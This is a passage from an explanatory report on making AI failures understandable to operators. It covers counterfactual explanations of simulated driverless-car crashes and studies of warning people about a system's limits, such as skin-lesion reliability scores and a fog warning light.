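They tested 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians, with 200 random removals for the faster search.

| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Simulation runs, every combination | Simulation runs, faster search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

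The faster search found the smallest explanation in every case. It needed about a third as many runs with 15 obstacles but nearly four times as many with six. King's College London's announcement, *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), claims reductions of "orders of magnitude". The largest reduction in the results is roughly elevenfold, from 1,152 runs to 109, in a version that skips the final step of shrinking the explanation. With 15 obstacles, that version's median explanation contained 9.5 of them instead of three.

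Engineers can check these explanations by rerunning the simulation, which makes them more trustworthy than a heat map. They can also use this approach to tell whether either sensor's report is enough to trigger braking or both are required, which Shapley values could not show in the earlier braking example. To find out, they check whether one report alone reproduces the braking.

The method identifies which obstacles led to the crash, but not why the network steered badly around them. It also treats each obstacle as either present or absent. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, extended it to account for how far obstacles would have to move to avoid the crash. An engineer could then learn that shifting one obstacle slightly would have prevented it. In tests on two driving simulators, they found that the extended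 method guided the search better than the original.

In the university's announcement, Elimelech says that failure statistics can predict how likely another failure is but cannot explain a particular crash, and he calls such explanations vital for building trust. Elimelech and colleagues tested their method on crashes but not with people, so its effect on trust is unknown. The method needs hundreds of simulation runs, which would take too long to help an operator as her car approaches an obstacle. She could benefit later if engineers used the results to fix the fault or warn her about situations where it occurs.

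### Stating limits before the action

Operators may need to know when a system is likely to fail more than they need to know why it acted. Notes for a 2019 National Academies panel cite successful systems that had opaque algorithms but gave users enough context to judge the proposed solution themselves. Learning a system's limits early enough can also help operators decide whether to use it at all, whereas arguments for and against an answer come only after the system has produced it.

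In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, information about uncertainty helped people reject bad advice, which supports this approach. The skin lesion study by Ventura and colleagues is less encouraging. Before they began, some participants learned from examples that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the system's prediction. Their case-by-case trust ratings differed from those of people who had seen no examples, but how closely the ratings matched the system's performance differed significantly in only three of six analyses. Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

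Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. In their analysis of calibration, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the case-by-case ratings, and the information added about 3%. Part of that gap may arise because they measured calibration as the distance between a rating and the system's actual performance. If the system is right 60% of the time in one set and 90% in another, a person who always answers 70% is off by 10 points in the first set and 20 in the second, even if she notices no difference between them. In the raw trust ratings, the set of cases and the information explained nearly equal shares of the variation, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

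A more basic difficulty is that a system may give no sign that it has reached its limits. The system in the skin lesion study displayed a reliability score to signal this, based on how the network processed each picture compared with similar training examples. A low score indicates that a picture differs from those the network was trained on. But the score may be high even when the network is wrong, if the picture closely resembles its training data.

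Even an imperfect warning can help. The recognition aid in the introductory example failed only in fog, in 10 cases out of 100. Suppose a warning light comes on in eight of those cases and, by mistake, in nine of the 90 clear ones. If the operator uses her own judgement whenever the light is on, and that judgement is right 70% of the time, she gets about 93 cases right, compared with 90 if she always relies on the aid. The light stops being useful if it comes on in 19 or more of the clear cases.

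An operator cannot measure these rates during a mission, but engineers can measure them beforehand. If a system marks 1,000 answers as 90% likely to be right, about 900 of them should be right. Engineers would have to check this separately for fog, darkness and any other condition that matters, and repeat the check after each update.
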